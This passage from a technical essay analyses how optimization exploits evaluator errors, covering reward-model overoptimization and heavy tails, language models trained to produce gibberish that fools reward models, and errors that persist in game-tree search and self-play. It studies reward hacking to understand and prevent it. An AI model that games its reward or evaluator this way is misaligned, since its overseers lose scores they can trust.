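All the reassuring theorems assume that error and true value are independent, an assumption that the alarming theorems about KL divergence do not make. Kwa and colleagues say that real reward models probably violate this assumption, and that obvious ways to weaken it do not work.

Their counterexample uses a true value V with a standard normal distribution. When V is between −1 and 1, the error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4, and otherwise there is no error. The evaluator is therefore right on average at every true value, and its errors are light-tailed. But almost every state that scores above 10 has a mediocre true value and a large positive error, because true values above 10 are far rarer than such errors. The paper gives 0 as the limit of the average true value as the score threshold rises. The limit should be 1, because states with V near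 1 need a slightly smaller error to pass the threshold and so come to dominate. The counterexample still holds, because the average true value levels off at one standard deviation above the mean.

When the error depends on the true value, optimization can also give much worse results than no optimization. In the example of the one-in-a-million flaw, the states with an error of 30 also have a true value of −10. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where the error has the same mean and variance at every level of true value, but its tail gets heavier as the true value gets worse. Harder selection then favors worse and worse states, and the average true value falls toward minus infinity.

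Light tails are therefore weaker evidence of safety than the theorems might suggest. Even when an evaluator's large errors are rare, the kind of state they occur on matters a great deal. Kwa and colleagues themselves use dependence to explain why light-tailed reward models still suffer from overoptimization.

### Evaluators with a maximum score

A game evaluator such as AlphaZero's gives scores between −1 and 1, so its errors can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense, and its proxy reward can't grow without limit. Kwa and colleagues list bounding the reward as one way to prevent catastrophic Goodhart. But a bounded evaluator can still score a lost position at 0.99, which is nearly the largest error possible, and losing is the worst outcome of a single game.

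For a bounded evaluator, the useful quantity is the chance that a state is bad given that its score is close to the maximum. Let *a* be the share of all states that are bad and score near the maximum, and *g* the share that are good and do so. The chance is then

*a* / (*a* + *g*).

Suppose that in ordinary games 5% of positions are real wins that score near 1, and one position in 100,000 is a loss that scores just as high. A near-maximal score is then wrong 0.02% of the time. If an opponent steers play so that these misjudged losses make up 10% of positions while real wins stay at 5%, a near-maximal score is wrong 67% of the time.

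Here, unlike with an unbounded error, more candidates can't raise the score further once an optimizer nearly always finds a state with the maximum score, and the chance of a bad pick settles at *a*/(*a* + *g*). That chance has to be calculated for the scores the optimizer actually reaches, because bad states could be rare among scores above 0.9 but common among scores above 0.999.

The simplest bounded evaluator is a pass/fail test. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied language models that keep writing programs until one passes a set of unit tests, which check a program's output on selected inputs. Some wrong programs pass. Resampling can't remove these false positives, so accuracy can't exceed the share of passing programs that are correct.

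The researchers estimated this ceiling on two sets of programming exercises by running the passing programs through much more thorough tests. Weaker models had lower ceilings, although the original tests were the same for every model. Even with unlimited attempts, several of them could not have matched a single attempt by a stronger model, GPT-4o. When wrong programs were penalized, the best number of attempts was often below 10, partly because false positives are common on the problems that need many attempts. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found a similar gap in mathematics, where measured accuracy was higher under automatic checking than under manual checking at every number of samples tested.

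For graded scores, *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much mistakes at the top matter. It assumes that the true reward and the proxy are both spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the base policy, so the proxy's only possible error is to put answers in the wrong order. With a KL penalty of strength β, an answer with proxy score *u* gains weight in proportion to e^(*u*/β). If β is 0.1, the top tenth of answers by proxy score receives 63% of the optimized policy's probability, and the bottom half receives 0.7%. Scrambling the order of the bottom half would therefore have almost no effect. The KL divergence is 1.3 nats whether the top tenth contains the best answers or the worst, so it cannot be used to detect a mistake there.

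### Measured tails

To find out which case real reward models fall into, Kwa and colleagues tested two open ones, Starling 7B-alpha and a smaller model based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 shorter sequences written by the chatbot Llama 2 7B-chat.

Starling's scores looked approximately normal for the chatbot's text but were ambiguous for random tokens. The smaller model's scores for random tokens also looked approximately normal. One plot of Starling's scores for random tokens had an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. The Hill estimator, which uses the largest values in a sample to estimate how slowly a tail falls, was about 0.20 for the highest of these scores. That would fit a power law of 1/*t*⁵, but the estimate didn't settle at that value. The chatbot's text is the better guide, since nobody would start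 optimizing from a model that writes random tokens.

A sample of 16,000 can also easily miss kinds of answer rarer than about 1 in 5,000. The test also measures the score U, while the theorems about true value depend on the error X. Kwa and colleagues consider it unlikely that the error would be heavy-tailed when the score is light-tailed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest, more speculatively, that this could happen easily. If the evaluator gives ordinary scores to some answers that do enormous harm, it makes enormous errors without producing extreme scores.

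To look further into the tail, Kwa and colleagues ran a search that used the network's gradients to find token sequences with high scores. The best one scored 2.2377, and its log-probability under Llama 2 7B-chat was −1339.70, which is about 1 in 10⁵⁸². They then considered a policy that behaves like the chatbot 99% of the time and produces this sequence the other 1%. Its KL cost is

0.01 × (log 0.01 + 1339.70) ≈ 13.35 nats.

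The paper reports a gain in average score of 0.0257, but its expression, 0.01 × (2.2377 − 0.3329), equals 0.0190. Adding the two numbers gives 0.0257, so either the expression or the reported gain probably has a sign error. The gain is tiny either way. With the same 13.35 nats, an optimizer could always return an answer from the top 1 in 630,000 by score. If scores are normal, those answers average nearly five standard deviations above the mean.

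So an input can have an inflated score and still be useless to an optimizer that samples from the base policy or is penalized for diverging from it. This input's probability and score were both too low to make it worth exploiting. However, the search covered only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, and Kwa and colleagues don't rule out that a better search would find a heavy tail.

Later work has found much larger errors. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) tested a reward model that ranked first on a standard benchmark. Random tokens scored −3.42 on average, and GPT-5's answers scored 17.48. The researchers then used reinforcement learning, with no KL penalty, to search for high-scoring text outside natural language. The two versions of their method produced gibberish that averaged 33.64 and 43.78. All 800 outputs from the second version beat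 the GPT-5 answer to the same prompt, while none of the random sequences did. Testing only random tokens would have suggested that this reward model reliably gives nonsense low scores. The result doesn't contradict the light tails that Kwa and colleagues measured, because it concerns a different reward model and an optimizer that was not constrained to stay near ordinary text.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, report that scores from common open reward models look approximately light-tailed on ordinary prompts. But when they trained a model, with a KL penalty, to exploit a reward model using gibberish, the upper tail of the scores became heavier than a normal curve's. The outputs' scores from a second reward model, which they used as a stand-in for true quality, rose and then fell.

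Replacing the KL penalty with one based on Rényi divergence made the tail lighter and prevented the decline. Rényi divergence is a family of measures that includes KL, and its higher orders penalize large increases in probability more heavily. At order 2, it is the logarithm of the coverage coefficient C. The researchers prove that limiting the divergence also limits the gain in proxy score for a broad class of heavy tails. That class excludes power laws, and the theorem doesn't guarantee anything about true value.

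In another experiment, the researchers made the tail heavy on purpose by raising the size of each score to a power of up to 10 and keeping its sign. This preserves the order of the answers, so an optimizer that uses only the ranking, such as best-of-*n*, would pick the same ones as before. Training with a KL penalty had been stable, but after the change the second reward model's scores rose and then collapsed. Changing the size of the scores can therefore cause an optimizer to fail if it weighs score against divergence.

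Hill estimates for individual prompts vary widely too. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) computes them for 500 prompts with 1,024 answers each, after scaling the scores to between 0 and 1. On this bounded scale, a heavy tail means many answers score close to the maximum. If the tail index κ is 2, about 10% of answers score within 0.01 of the maximum, and if κ is 0.5, about 1 in 10,000 do. The paper's method selects aggressively when the tail is light and cautiously when it is heavy, and in its tests it reached higher true rewards than a method that was always cautious. But the index describes only the scores. If a tenth of the answers to a prompt score near the maximum, the question could be easy, or the evaluator could be giving high scores to bad answers. Telling these apart requires an independent check on the answers.

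## What tree search does with a wrong evaluation

Unlike best-of-*n*, tree search can check a position's score after assigning it, because later visits can explore the moves that follow. This check works well when the network correctly scores a position a move or two later, but poorly when it makes the same error on the following positions.

### One visit, step by step

AlphaZero-style programs decide which moves to follow with a rule called PUCT. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, uses a standard form of it in a chess program trained for two and a half days on one eight-GPU computer. At each position in the tree, the search follows the move *a* with the largest value of

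Q(*a*) + *c* × P(*a*) × √N / (1 + *n*(*a*)).

Q(*a*) is the average score from earlier visits through move *a*, from the viewpoint of the player whose turn it is. P(*a*) is the policy network's probability for the move, usually called the prior. N is the number of earlier visits that continued from this position, and *n*(*a*) is the number of those that followed *a*. The constant *c*, which is 1.5 in Braun's program, scales the second term, an exploration bonus.

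Suppose that 64 visits have gone through a position with three moves:

| Move | Prior | Visits | Average value | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 47 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| B | 0.3 | 14 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| C | 0.1 | 3 | −0.05 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

The next visit follows A and continues down the tree by the same rule, using averages from the opponent's viewpoint at the opponent's turns. Suppose it ends at a new position that scores −0.6 for the first player. The program reverses the sign of this score at each level as it updates the averages. A's average falls to (47 × 0.20 − 0.6)/48, or 0.18, and its total falls to 0.33. B's total is still 0.34, so the visit after that follows B.

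### How search limits an error

The prior keeps improbable moves out of the tree. In Braun's program, an unvisited move starts with a value somewhat below that of its parent position. If this starting value is *g* below the average of the best alternative, the bonus has to make up the difference, which takes at least (*g*/(*c* × P))² visits to the position. With *g* at 0.3 and *c* at 1.5, the position needs at least 400 visits before the search tries a move with a 1% prior, 40,000 for a 0.1% prior, and four million for a 0.01% prior. A position that the value network would badly overscore may therefore never enter the tree if it can only be reached through an unlikely move. But the same delay applies to an unlikely move that would refute the program's plan.

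Averaging reduces the effect of a single bad score. Suppose the network gives a new position +1 when the true value is −1. After one more visit with a correct score, the average is 0, and after nine it is (1 − 9)/10, or −0.8. Silver and colleagues argue that this gives MCTS an advantage over conventional chess programs, which pass the best score up the tree instead of the average. Errors tend to cancel in an average, but taking the best score passes the largest errors upward. If 100 equally good positions have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.2, their average is typically off by 0.02, but the highest of the 100 scores is about 0.5 too high.

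Averaging also dilutes correct scores. Suppose a move has averaged 0.5 over 1,000 visits when the search finds a reply that refutes it. Even if every later visit returns −1, the move needs about 150 of them to fall below a rival at 0.3, and 500 to reach zero. Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2012), in *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods*, found that recovering from poor early choices can therefore take a great deal of computation.

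The third protection is the simulated opponent. Braun gives the example of a network that prefers a move because it wins a pawn. The search chooses replies from the opponent's viewpoint, so once it finds a dangerous one, later visits concentrate on that reply, where the overscored move is most likely to fail, and the average value of the pawn-winning move drops. If only one of 30 legal replies refutes a move, checking one reply at random would find it one time in 30. In Braun's program, a search of 600 visits chose the same move as a search of 10,000 visits in only 72.4% of positions, so further visits were still changing many decisions.

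But the program simulates its opponent with the same network it uses for its own moves. If the value network scores a doomed group of stones as safe, attacking the group appears to gain the opponent nothing, so the search gives the attack few visits.

### Errors that last for many moves

The calculation with nine follow-up visits assumed that the error was local, so those visits returned correct scores. When an error is persistent, the network also misjudges the positions that follow, so nine more visits return nine more scores of +1 and the average does not change. More generally, if every score in one part of the tree is 0.4 too high, with independent noise of 0.2 on top, a hundred visits reduce the noise in the average to 0.02 but do not reduce the 0.4 error.

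If an evaluation stays wrong for several moves, the search has to look beyond those moves to correct it. With three plausible moves per turn, looking 10 moves ahead (counting each player's moves separately) means searching 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, lines of play. Looking 15 moves ahead means searching about 14 million. In its match against Stockfish, AlphaZero had a minute per move and searched 80,000 positions a second. At that speed, it could have covered the 10-move tree in about a second, but the 15-move tree would have taken several minutes.

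Those figures assume that the search tries every combination. If it always tried the opponent's refuting move first, it would only have to check the program's three options at each of the program's turns, or 243 lines for 10 moves and 2,187 for 15. A good policy network brings the number of lines searched closer to these figures, but one that gives the refuting moves very low priors increases it, because the search doesn't try each of those moves until its bonus has grown large enough.

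Futility Closet's *Looking Ahead* (2022) describes a persistent evaluation error in checkers. Chinook, a program developed by Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues, was searching 20 moves deep against the champion Marion Tinsley and rated its own position as better. Several moves later it rated the position as equal, then as better for Tinsley, and finally the programmers resigned. Tinsley had known he had a won game just one move after Chinook's mistake. According to Schaeffer, Chinook would have needed to search 60 moves ahead to see that its tenth move lost. Chinook used conventional search rather than MCTS, but neither method could search 60 moves by brute force, because three plausible moves per turn would produce about 4 × 10²⁸ lines.

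### Search as optimization with a penalty

The prior's influence weakens as the search goes on, and there is a precise way to describe this. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, show that PUCT approximately solves the same kind of problem as training a chatbot with a KL penalty. Let *y* be the share of visits that each move receives at a position with *k* legal moves. These shares come close to maximizing

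(average of Q under *y*) − λ × KL(P, *y*), where λ = *c* × √N / (*k* + N).

The search therefore trades off high values against a penalty for leaving the prior. The KL divergence runs from the prior to the visit shares, the reverse of the usual direction for chatbots. It would be infinite if a move with a positive prior got no share, so every such move keeps some. It also penalizes promoting an unlikely move less than the usual direction does. Raising one move from 1% to 85%, and shrinking the others in proportion, gives a divergence of 1.8 nats in this direction and 3.5 in the usual one.

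The exact solution gives each move a share of λ × P(*a*) / (α − Q(*a*)), with α set so that the shares add up to 1. With many visits, λ shrinks roughly as 1/√N. The next table applies this to a position with 20 legal moves, where one move has a prior of 1% and an average value 0.1 above all the others.

| Visits | Penalty weight λ | Share of visits for the unlikely move |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.125 | 4% |
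| 1,000 | 0.047 | 54% |
| 10,000 | 0.015 | 85% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0015 | 99% |

This is what a search should do if the move really is better by 0.1, but if the 0.1 is a persistent error, the same visits move the program from a good choice to a bad one. More search therefore weakens the protection that the prior gave, but it also gathers evidence that may correct Q. Only the first effect has a counterpart in best-of-*n*.

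The table holds Q fixed, but Q changes during a real search. Grill and colleagues prove that if the ideal shares stay constant, the actual shares are within (*k* − 1)/(*k* + N) of them, or about 2 percentage points for 20 moves and 1,000 visits. When Q changes, the visit counts lag behind, and a newly discovered good line may need many more visits before the shares reflect it. They built a version of AlphaZero that uses the exact solution instead of the visit counts, and it did better than the original on Atari games and simulated control tasks, especially with small search budgets.

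They prove a similar result for UCT, an older selection rule that has no policy network. In both cases the penalty applies at each position separately, so small departures from the prior can add up over a long line of play to a position that self-play would almost never reach. Small departures added up in the same way for the insulin policy that gave slightly too little at every decision.

### Does enough search remove the error?

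One argument holds that the network only saves time, and that its errors stop affecting the result if the search runs long enough. Go and chess programs search with the true rules, so they score finished games exactly. PUCT's bonus for a neglected move grows with √N, so every move with a nonzero prior eventually gets another visit. In a finite game, the search must then reach every ending. The network scores each position only once, when it enters the tree, while the search keeps adding exact results from the endings. The network's share of each average therefore shrinks toward zero, visits concentrate on the best moves, and the values approach those of perfect play.

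UCT's bonus is proportional to √(log N / *n*(*a*)), which keeps growing for a move that gets no visits. Coquelin and Munos (2007), in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, note that the search therefore visits every position infinitely often, so in the limit it makes mistakes more and more rarely. The rules must be exact, because a search inside a learned simulator would converge on the best play in the simulator rather than in the real game.

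Coquelin and Munos also designed a simple problem on which the long run is extremely long. *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) corrected the proofs and extended them to AlphaZero's rule. In the 20-step version, a single player can stop or continue at each step. Stopping at the first step gives a reward of 0.95, and the reward for stopping falls by 0.05 with each later step, reaching 0 at the last. Continuing at every step gives the highest reward, 1.

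Before the search can find the best payoff, the number of visits at each step must be at least the square of the number at the next step, divided by a constant. With a 50:50 prior and *c* at 4, Orseau and Munos's formula gives a minimum of 2²⁵⁶ visits, or about 10⁷⁷, whereas trying every sequence of 20 choices would take about a million attempts. (The paper gives a minimum above 10²⁰⁰, apparently because it used natural logarithms where the formula requires base 2.)

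This problem was designed to mislead the search, and it has neither a value network nor a useful prior. A policy network that strongly favored continuing would help the search correct itself in fewer visits. The result is therefore poor evidence of how quickly search corrects evaluation errors in Go or chess. But it shows that we can't infer anything useful from the convergence guarantee alone about a search of a thousand or ten million visits.

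### When looking further ahead makes play worse

Extra visits are not guaranteed to help, which makes slow convergence a bigger problem. Researchers have known this since around 1980, and they use the term "lookahead pathology" for cases where extra visits don't help.

The early results concern minimax, the method behind conventional chess programs. It scores the positions at some depth and works back up the tree, assuming each player picks the score best for them. Nau (1980), in *Pathology on Game Trees*, studied trees in which every position is a win for one side and the evaluator makes independent errors on different positions. Where a player's choice matters, *m* moves are right and *n* are wrong. Nau proved that for almost every evaluator, and all but finitely many values of *m* and *n*, deeper search pushes the chance of choosing a right move toward *m*/(*m* + *n*), the same as picking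 at random. This happens because with more levels, all the moves become increasingly likely to end up with the same score. The effect disappears only if the search reaches the end of the game.

Nau noted that chess and checkers programs do not seem to behave this way. One difference is that real games can end early. In *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, Abramson (2013) ran a program with two evaluators, one that recognized wins only at the bottom of the tree and one that recognized them at various depths. Deeper search made play worse only with the first evaluator. Another difference is that nearby positions in real games depend on each other. A player who is winning now is usually still winning two moves later. *Lookahead Pathology in Real Time Path Finding* (Bulitko and Luštrek, 2006) describes this dependence as the most common explanation.

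Similarity between positions also has a drawback. A network that misjudges one position will often misjudge the similar ones that follow, so its errors persist. Nau's independent errors are therefore hard for minimax to handle but easy for averaging. Almost the reverse is true when a Go program misjudges a whole family of positions.

Later work also found pathology in some situations in real games. *When is it better not to look ahead?* (Nau, Luštrek and colleagues, 2010) tested two chess endgames, a modified version of the board game kalah, and the 8-puzzle, a sliding-tile puzzle, and found situations in all three games where looking further ahead was counterproductive. Pathology can also occur in problems without an opponent. Luštrek and Bulitko's *Thinking Too Much* found some degree of it in over 90% of the pathfinding problems they considered.

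The best-known difficulty for MCTS is the trap. In *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*, Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010) define a level-*k* trap as a position, reached by one bad move, from which the opponent has a forced win *k* moves deep. They took positions from grandmaster chess games after 47 moves, counting each side's moves separately, and found that about 12% were one move away from a trap of level 5 or less. They argue that such abrupt losses are very unlikely in Go because the result depends on territory across the whole board.

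They then ran UCT with random playouts on chess positions containing traps. The true value of every trap move is −1.

| Trap level | UCT's value for its own best move | UCT's value for the trap move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.083 | −0.250 |
| 3 | +0.020 | −0.012 |
| 5 | −0.056 | −0.066 |
| 7 | +0.011 | +0.004 |

For the deeper traps, UCT could hardly distinguish a losing move from the best one, and more visits did not fix this. When the search started inside the trap and was allowed ten times as many positions as minimax needed to find the forced win, UCT identified the level-3 trap but usually still valued the level-5 and level-7 traps above −0.15. In the level-7 case, it spent nearly 95% of its time searching more than seven moves ahead, mostly in lines where the opponent had already missed the win.

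To see whether the random playouts were to blame, the same researchers replaced them with the evaluator from GNU Chess, a conventional program. In *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods*, Ramanujan and colleagues report that the new version was far stronger, but that with 50,000 visits it only matched a minimax search two moves deep. They also found "soft traps", where a bad move loses a significant advantage rather than the game, in 52% of the 50 complete grandmaster games they analyzed.

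AlphaZero's results against Stockfish suggest that a strong network can overcome much of this problem. Silver and colleagues also found that AlphaZero gained more from extra thinking time than Stockfish did. A plausible reason is that its policy network usually gives the refuting move a high prior, so the search finds it early. The remaining dangerous traps would then be those where the policy network gives the refutation a low prior and the value network overrates the position.

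*Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) shows MCTS getting worse with more search in artificial games, which none of the evidence above does. In these games, whenever a player in a winning position has a choice, one move always keeps the win, and each of the others loses it with a probability called the critical rate. Nguyen and Ramanujan generated 500 games for each combination of settings and ran UCT with 10 to 100,000 visits, using scores drawn from the real distribution of Stockfish's evaluations.

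At a critical rate of 1, where every move but one loses, more search led to fewer correct decisions whatever the other settings. At 0.9 this happened mainly when there were many moves to choose from and the search explored widely. At 0.5 it almost never happened.

Nguyen and Ramanujan prove that, at a critical rate of 1, UCT gets worse with more visits even when every score is exactly right, provided the exploration constant is large enough. The search then spreads its visits evenly over the tree. Deep in such a tree, the fraction of winning positions is nearly the same after a good move as after a bad one, so the moves' averages converge and no longer show which move is better. The constant in the proof is extreme (about 330 for a search of 100 visits), but far smaller ones were enough in the experiments.

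Nguyen and Ramanujan also measured critical rates in chess, using deep Stockfish searches as the standard. The rate was above 0.9 in about 40–50% of the positions they sampled. However, the measure counts every legal move, and most legal chess moves are blunders that a trained policy network would rarely consider. Their games also lacked a prior, and the scores of neighboring positions had independent errors. The result is a good reason to test whether more search helps in a new application, as they recommend, but it is weak evidence that more search makes AlphaZero-style programs worse in ordinary play.

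### How much strength search adds

In measurements of ordinary play, larger searches mostly bring steady but shrinking gains. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. On a 9×9 board, Jones gave selected networks search trees of 1 to 512 positions. As the tree grew, each network's strength followed an S-shaped curve. Ten times as much training could replace about fifteen times as much search.

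Jones also found that a player with twice its opponent's training compute wins about two-thirds of the time. The same win rate occurs in a toy game where each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins. This game is best-of-*n* with a perfect evaluator, so players always gain from drawing more. Jones says the similarity may be a coincidence, and it doesn't show that evaluator error is unimportant.

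Braun provides the most detailed recent figures for chess, having rated the program against Stockfish 13 at fixed search limits. The main network has 6.3 million parameters. The smaller network in the last column has about 470,000 and learned from the main network's self-play games.

| Visits per move | Elo, main network | Elo, smaller network |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy only) | 1,658 | – |
| 100 | 2,456 | – |
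| 1,000 | 2,925 | – |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 2,697 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 2,873 |

Going from 100 to 1,000 visits added 469 points, while going from 10,000 to 100,000 added only 137. The smaller gain may come partly from the larger searches running several visits in parallel, which makes each choice slightly less informed. In a separate test at 1,000 visits, searches with 16 parallel visits scored about 45 points lower, a difference within the margin of error.

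The comparison between the two networks is a better test of whether search washes out evaluator error. The smaller network with 100,000 visits was rated about 50 points below the main network with 1,000, although the uncertainty in the two ratings is about as large. A hundred times as much search had only roughly made up for the weaker network. At equal search, the gap was 417 points with 10,000 visits and 378 with 100,000, a decrease too small to distinguish from noise. In an earlier comparison of a network with a compressed copy, the gap grew as the search deepened, and Braun concludes that search had amplified the better prior "rather than washing out approximation error". If search does wash out evaluator error in chess, it does so far too slowly to matter at these budgets.

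Other games and evaluators fit the same broad pattern. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024) uses a language model as the evaluator for MCTS. With 100 visits, search added 68 Elo points in chess and at least 244 in Connect Four, and the chess gains grew with the logarithm of the number of visits. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that its 9×9 Go agents also get stronger with more search. In *AlphaViT* (2024), however, MCTS improved at Connect Four on an enlarged board up to 1,600 visits, gained nothing from 3,200, and was only about 30 points stronger at 6,400.

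All these ratings come from ordinary play, so they barely reflect errors on positions that it rarely reaches. Even with ten million visits per move, KataGo lost 72% of its games against the program that Gleave and colleagues trained to exploit it.

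## Which errors self-play leaves uncorrected, and how often they occur

KataGo played millions of training games against itself without correcting the errors behind those losses. Self-play corrects an error only if the program plays through the misjudged position and the result contradicts the network's score. Training therefore tends to remove the errors that lose games in self-play and leave the rest in place.

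### The training loop as a filter

Suppose White can move to a familiar position worth 0.1 to White, on the usual scale from −1 to +1, or to a trap worth −0.5 that the network scores at 0.6. White plays into the trap and loses about three games out of four, and training lowers the score. Once the score falls below 0.1, White goes back to the familiar position and no longer plays the games that were correcting the score. The network can keep scoring the trap at just under 0.1, which is still almost 0.6 too high.

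An error in the other direction may never be corrected. If the second position is really worth 0.5 and the network scores it at −0.2, White never plays it, so no game result corrects the score. Black would enter the position, since underrating it for White means overrating it for Black, but only White can choose the move that leads there.

In practice, AlphaZero-style programs choose some of their training moves partly at random, and a network that learns from one position also changes its scores for similar ones. But a position that takes several unlikely moves to reach still rarely appears in training.

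Wang and colleagues argue that self-play will usually have found the easy exploits already, so the trained program is immune to them. They add that self-play might also remove harder ones, because idealized forms of it provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. Real training has no such guarantee, and even at an equilibrium some scores could be wrong, because a program can be unbeatable without correctly evaluating positions it never allows to arise.

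### Mistakes that both players share

When a network scores a doomed group as safe, a search neglects attacks on that group. Self-play neglects them too, because one network plays both sides. If the group is White's, Black doesn't attack it and White doesn't defend it. The group survives, White wins, and the result matches the network's score.

The training loss does not reveal this error, because it compares the score with the results of self-play rather than of perfect play. If Black happens to find the capture in 1% of these games, White's average result is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, and a score of 0.98 minimizes the squared error. Under perfect play White's result is −1, so the same score is off by 1.98, when the largest possible error is 2.

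Black's chance of finding the capture by accident depends on how many of the moves in the capture the network rates as pointless. In a hypothetical example, the position arises in one game in 10,000, which would be 420 of the 4.2 million games in KataGo's main run. Black plays each of those moves 5% of the time.

| Pointless-looking moves the capture needs | Expected captures in 420 games |
|---|---|
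| 1 | 21 |
| 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.0001 |

Self-play should correct short tactical errors quickly, because a search can find a short capture without luck. If a capture lies beyond the search's reach, self-play comes across it only by chance. The errors left after training are therefore likely to include the persistent ones, which search also has trouble correcting.

A Go forum post, *a rare katago l&d issue* (2021), describes a game that KataGo played against itself. White left a big group open to capture, but Black missed the chance to kill it on move 173 and resigned soon afterwards. Both sides had overlooked the same weakness, and White won as if the group had been safe. A training game that ended this way would have reinforced the error. The post also says that KataGo used to score a certain unusual standoff, in which neither side can capture the other, as a dead group, but began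 to score it correctly around January 2021.

A program trained against one fixed opponent has the same problem. In the discussion below the article by Gleave and colleagues, an experienced Go player observed that their program, which beats KataGo, often blunders several times after reaching a winning position. KataGo rarely punishes these blunders, so the program never learns that they are mistakes.

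### Starting self-play from the problem

If missing data causes these errors, games that start from the misjudged positions should correct them. In 2019, KataGo's developer tried this with what is often considered the hardest Go problem ever composed, from a collection dating back to 1713. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* reports that existing programs, including KataGo, missed many of the key moves. KataGo then trained for another week without being given any correct moves or evaluations, and about 70% of its self-play games started from positions in the problem.

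By the end of the week, KataGo had rediscovered most of the surprising tactics that human analysts had found, though it found one of the strangest only in the last few days. It also suggested a few new moves. Some of its scores were still far from those from deeper analysis, and in some lines it needed tens of thousands of visits to settle on the right move.

The run was informal, and nobody repeated it under controlled conditions. Still, it is good evidence that the network was capable of much better evaluations and that ordinary self-play had not supplied the positions it needed to learn them. The remedy depended on someone knowing where the problem was, because about five-sixths of the special games started from variations of the problem, many of which came from earlier human analysis.

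David Silver, one of AlphaZero's creators, is more optimistic about ordinary self-play. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, he discussed AlphaGo's "delusions", persistent holes in its evaluation that led to mistakes. The team had collected 100 positions with delusions, and he said that a system suffers fewer of them the more its designers trust trial-and-error learning to correct its errors. *Creator David Silver On AlphaZero's (Infinite?) Strength* quotes him as saying that the way to correct delusions was more iterations of reinforcement learning.

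KataGo's improvement on the standoff fits this view. But people are most likely to notice delusions that come up in play, and further self-play is most likely to correct those same delusions, so a collection of known delusions probably over-represents the correctable ones.

### Errors that search keeps out of the training games

By protecting a program from an error, search can also prevent the network from learning to correct it. If the search finds that the network has overrated a position, the program avoids that position. The network trains on positions that occur in games, not on every position in the search tree, so it may make the same error the next time.

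Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, changes the search so that self-play goes into such positions. On the program's own turns in the tree, the search uses the ordinary PUCT rule. On the opponent's turns, it uses that rule only until a position has had a fixed number of visits, N. It then freezes the visit counts and picks each later reply *a* at random, with probability

P(*a*) = (visits to *a* when the counts froze) / N.

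Suppose N is 5, and four of the opponent's first five visits went to reply A and one to reply B. The search will then follow A 80% of the time and B 20%, even if later visits show that B refutes the program's plan. An ordinary search would move most of its visits to B. If N is larger than the whole search, the two methods are identical.

The program searches its own moves deeply but in effect plans against an opponent who searches very little, so it favors positions that a shallow search misjudges. The same assumption makes it stronger when it starts a chess game without its queen against a weaker player.

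Joshi gives an example from a self-play chess game with N set to 5. White was to move in a roughly equal position, and ordinary search would have played a quiet rook move. Search-contempt chose a pawn push instead. Without search, the network scored the resulting position at 0.004, almost exactly even, but the searched value was −0.82, close to a certain loss for White. One move later, the network's own score dropped to −0.34.

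Ordinary search rejects the pawn move, so the position never enters the training data. This error is local, because searching slightly deeper starts to correct it. The program can avoid the error in play as long as it has enough visits to search that far, but the raw network's evaluation remains wrong by about 0.8.

The usual way to add variety to training games is to make move choices more random, which also adds plain blunders. Joshi compared this approach with search-contempt, using settings that produced the same ratio of decisive games to draws. Search-contempt won the 100-game match with 37 wins, 46 draws and 17 losses, an advantage of about 70 Elo points. With so few games, the real advantage could be anywhere between about 20 and 120. A quick look through the games suggested that "interesting" positions were 20 to 30 times as common as in ordinary self-play.

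Joshi proposes a training schedule based on search-contempt but did not train a network with it, so whether it would correct such errors is untested. The method is also unlikely to find errors that shallow and deep searches share, because it favors positions where the two disagree. If both score a doomed group as safe, self-play would reach such positions no more often than before.

### Errors measured against proven answers

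Errors are hard to measure because nobody knows the true value of most positions. Life-and-death problems in Go, which ask whether a group can survive, are an exception because a solver can sometimes prove the answer. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (Shih, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined seven problems from a well-known collection and compared a network's scores with the proofs.

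The largest errors involved a rare pattern called *ishinoshita*, or "under the stones", in which a player lets the opponent capture several stones and then plays into the empty space to capture some of the opponent's stones in return. In one problem, the network gave White 0.99 in a position where Black wins. In another, which has a similar pattern, it gave Black 0.99 after White's correct first move. Search eventually brought that second score to −0.95, and the proof took between about 23,000 and 251,000 search nodes, depending on the solver. (A node is a position in the search tree, so the number of nodes is roughly comparable to the number of visits.)

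Shih and colleagues suggest that the network may have seen too few of these patterns in training, and propose adding more. The solver proved the correct answers, so the network's errors are certain, and they are almost as large as errors can be. But the network was small and specialized in life-and-death problems, and an amateur player chose the seven problems partly because they were unusual. The study therefore shows that near-total errors happen on rare patterns, but it can't be used to estimate how often KataGo makes them.

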